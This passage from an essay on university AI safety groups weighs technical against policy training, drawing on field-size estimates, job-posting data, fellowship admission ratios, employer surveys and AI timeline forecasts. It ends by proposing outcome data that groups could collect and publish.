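At the time of writing, the founders knew of about seven former participants who were working in AI safety, and guessed that the group was part of the reason for at least some of them. That is a good result for a first-year club that had hoped to get one to three students excited about the field. It is also compatible with the survey, because large changes in a few students would barely move the average.

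Follow-up after the course may matter more than the course's subject. UBC's founders twice invited participants to do short projects. Nobody completed one the first time, and two people came the second time. Georgia Tech's organisers asked people who had finished a fellowship to pick mentors from SPAR's list and spend a week or two on a follow-up idea, and offered to help contact the mentors. No one pursued a project independently afterwards. Georgia Tech's organisers now think people need frequent contact before they will consider switching careers. They recommend individual meetings above almost everything else, and a policy group could hold these as well as a technical group could.

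### How many people work in each part of the field

If organisers can't tell from outcomes which emphasis leads more students into the field, they could consider where the jobs are. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, and about 500 on non-technical work such as governance, policy and advocacy. The corresponding estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

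On those numbers, non-technical work grew fivefold in three years, or about 71% a year. The author's own model, fitted to the founding dates of organisations, gives growth of about 30% a year for non-technical staff and 21% for technical staff. So much of the apparent jump probably comes from counting more organisations the second time. The non-technical total also includes 20 people at the campaign group PauseAI and 15 at Open Philanthropy, which few students would think of as policy jobs.

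The technical total is odd too, because it includes five people at Harvard's AISST, a student group. The author made an intuitive guess at each organisation's staff numbers after looking at team pages, LinkedIn and published work. One reader suggested that the current figures could be 50–100% too low, based on how far the author had revised earlier ones upwards.

Even so, the field is much more evenly divided than most groups' courses. Technical work accounted for about 55% of the field's staff and about 75% of Georgia Tech's fellowship places. This doesn't mean groups should match the field, since the split among existing staff doesn't show where the openings for beginners are.

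Job advertisements come closer to openings. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analyses three years of advertisements, to March 2026, from the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. The board tags each advertisement with the main skills it calls for. Research appeared in 43% of them, policy in 24% and software engineering in 21%. The mix depends heavily on the employer:

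| Employer | Postings | Research | Policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI companies | 645 | 37% | 14% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 440 | 47% | 30% |
| Public institutions | 386 | 48% | 55% |
| Universities | 229 | 86% | 22% |

Nearly half of the policy postings also listed research skills, which here include non-technical research, so a student who can investigate a question and write up the answer has an advantage in either track. More than half of the public postings came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which hires many engineers. Policy skills appear in about three-quarters of the remaining public postings.

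The board misses jobs that organisations fill privately, and the analysis doesn't separate junior posts from senior ones. It also can't show how many people applied for each job, so a skill that appears in many listings may still be easy for employers to find.

### Competition for fellowships

MATS is one of the few programmes to publish applications by track, and its figures suggest that policy places were harder to get. For summer 2026, it had about 16 applicants per offer in the empirical track (1,683 for 107), 19 in technical governance (373 for 20) and 26 in policy and strategy (445 for 17).

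These ratios are rough because applicants could select several tracks and MATS counted them in each. The policy offers therefore include anyone who selected both policy and empirical research and then received an empirical place. Fewer than 17 of the offers may have been for policy places, which would make those places even more competitive.

About 45% of policy applicants to MATS reached the final stage, where mentors chose whom to take, compared with 38% of empirical applicants. Mentors then ranked only 15% of the remaining policy applicants, compared with 23% of the empirical ones. This looks more like a shortage of places or mentors than a shortage of plausible candidates, though policy mentors may have been pickier. MATS is mainly a technical programme, and a fellowship devoted to governance might have quite different figures. A student would need to compare both before concluding that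 policy is the more crowded route.

### What employers say they lack

Employers report shortages in both technical and governance work, but mostly of people with experience. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 people running AI safety organisations described their hiring needs. People with policy experience were among the hardest to find, along with potential chiefs of staff, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI.

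John Teichman of MATS heard something similar in 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Technical organisations had plenty of promising juniors and too few senior researchers to supervise them, so they hired only people who could work almost independently. For governance roles, the main shortage was of people with both policy knowledge and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Teichman interviewed fewer people about governance, so that finding is less certain.

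In a February 2026 survey of leaders, taken before a summit on existential risk, 58 of the 59 respondents chose up to three sub-fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Only about 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. The respondents were a selected group, and some were probably naming what they thought neglected rather than what they thought most valuable overall. One respondent argued that recruiting experienced people matters much more than recruiting juniors.

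This evidence moderately supports offering more policy training than most groups do. The case would be stronger if employers wanted new graduates. An eight-week course can't give students the experience of a year in a congressional office, though a technical course can teach them to reproduce a paper.

### Whether there is time

People who expect advanced AI within a few years have particular reason to doubt the value of policy training, since a government career can take a decade to build. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* says technical recruiting is also "on a deadline", set by the date when AI can do nearly every job people now do remotely.

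The guide, from early 2025, quoted a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo that gave a 50% chance of this by the end of 2027, including 19% for 2025 and 19% for 2026. Now that 2025 has passed and 2026 is nearly over, removing both years and leaving the rest of the forecast unchanged moves its halfway point to 2032. This adjustment is crude because it ignores anything forecasters have learned from two years of progress. But the result is similar to that of a February 2026 survey of the leaders, whose median date for a 50% chance of AI that could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy was 2033.

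A student who starts university now could have several years of work before then, if the route in is short enough. The leaders who answered 80,000 Hours thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty to start having an impact. That experience could include following legislation, building relationships and contributing to public consultations, some of which students can do before they graduate. Running a government department would take much longer, but few of the useful jobs are that senior.

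*Timelines to what* makes a different reply, about whether to take a degree that would help in a policy career. It recommends spreading one's forecast over several four-year presidential terms instead of planning around a single date. Suppose that a degree takes up the whole of the current term and then makes someone twice as useful. If the decisive period is certain to fall in the current term, the degree is worthless. But if there is only a 45% chance of that, the degree has an expected value of 1.1 (55% of 2), compared with 1 for starting work immediately. The degree also wins narrowly in the essay's own example. The essay adds that important decisions will probably fall both before and after any milestone, so policy work would still matter after the forecast date for advanced AI.

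#### What automation does to technical training

Research training is slow too, and AI is changing the work while students learn it. Some teams at leading AI companies told Teichman that their processes had completely changed in three years, and that they were moving towards AI agents that build whole features on their own. Experienced engineers got more out of these tools because they could tell when the code was badly designed. Junior engineers often accepted badly designed code and produced work that someone had to rewrite. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical tasks and more people with judgement about what to research, strategic sense and interpersonal skills.

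This weakens the usual case for putting technical work first. A bootcamp that teaches students to implement known methods trains them for the tasks employers most expect to hand over to AI. Governance work is more protected where it depends on trust and on knowing the right people, but much of it is reading documents and writing memos, which AI can also do. If AI systems do most safety research, somebody will still have to judge whether the results are sound, which could be an argument for technical training, provided students learn enough to find the mistakes.

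Benjamin Todd, the cofounder of 80,000 Hours, offers non-technical students some encouragement. In an interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, he argues that AI research could be automated within a few years, but that almost anyone can find a way to help, even without a technical background.

Short AI timelines are a clearer argument against student groups in general than against either the technical or the governance track. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* considers outreach to college students much less valuable if advanced AI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035 or 2045. Forethought's research note behind it, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), recommends weighing each scenario by its probability and by how much one's efforts could achieve in it. So an organiser who thinks 2027 is the most likely date might still plan for 2035,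 because teaching undergraduates could do the most good if advanced AI arrives then.

### Should groups train beginners at all?

Organisers at Georgia Tech and the University of Chicago disagreed in 2025 about which emphasis leads more students into the field. In *Lessons from a Year of University AI Safety Field Building*, the Georgia Tech organisers planned to spend less time teaching technical skills to new undergraduates, partly because advanced AI might arrive soon. They thought a good first-year student would need at least two years to become useful to industry, while most graduate students only had to redirect research they were already doing.

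The Chicago organiser replied that giving very junior students their first research experience was one of the most valuable things the group did. SPAR was becoming too competitive for them, so a university group could fill the gap. The organiser estimated that this brought a student's first job at a good research organisation forward by about a year, though the whole process would still take three years or more. That is too slow if the shortest forecasts are right. But groups have much more influence if five or more years are left, and the organiser thought students who stay at university should plan for that case. Three Chicago students who took short forecasts seriously had dropped out. The organiser admitted a bias, having always thought short forecasts less likely than most other organisers did.

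Georgia Tech's organisers replied that more than 95% of the new undergraduates who wanted to do research with them already had some exposure to technical research. They thought a first AI safety publication would help these students more than a first taste of research, and they wanted to keep the opportunities for the best people.

Each side could be right about its own campus, since Chicago's volunteers may have been less experienced. Georgia Tech also kept serving beginners, since undergraduates took more than half of its fellowship places in spring 2026.

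The exchange was about technical research, but it suggests an advantage for policy. Georgia Tech's members answered federal requests for comment within weeks, whereas the research projects that its organisers later mentored took far longer than planned. A policy student can probably produce a first public piece of work sooner, which is an advantage if such work is what helps a beginner most. It is unclear whether employers value it as much as a technical paper.

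### What groups would need to publish

A group with two tracks could start with records it probably already has. For each track and term, it could publish how many people applied, started and finished, and what they were doing one and three years later, including those who left the field. It could also ask applicants whether they already plan a career in AI safety or governance, ask again at the end, and use a code to link each person's two answers. For each of its 15 or so placements, Georgia Tech could report which course the person took and what they had planned beforehand.

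Asking alumni what helped them is useful but not sufficient. In a 2025 MATS survey, alumni most often credited the programme with improving their research or technical skill (32 people), strengthening their résumé (30) and giving them professional connections (24). MATS warns that the 123 respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful, and treats the answers as an upper bound on its impact. A student group could ask the same questions in both tracks but should expect the same bias.

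Rejected applicants would make a better comparison. Georgia Tech turned away most applicants to both courses in fall 2025, and could ask them in a few years what they are doing. The people it accepted were presumably stronger, so the fairest method would be to draw lots among applicants near the borderline. Drawing lots might lower the quality of the intake less than organisers fear. In three MATS cohorts, application data explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, according to MATS (2026).

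Getting a large enough sample is harder. Suppose that 10% of rejected applicants enter the field and a course raises this to 20%. A study would need about 200 admitted and 200 rejected applicants to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Georgia Tech would take nearly five years to fill 200 policy places. Comparing the effects of two tracks would require even more people. No single club can do this, but Kairos supports groups at dozens of universities and could ask them all to put the same few questions on their application forms.
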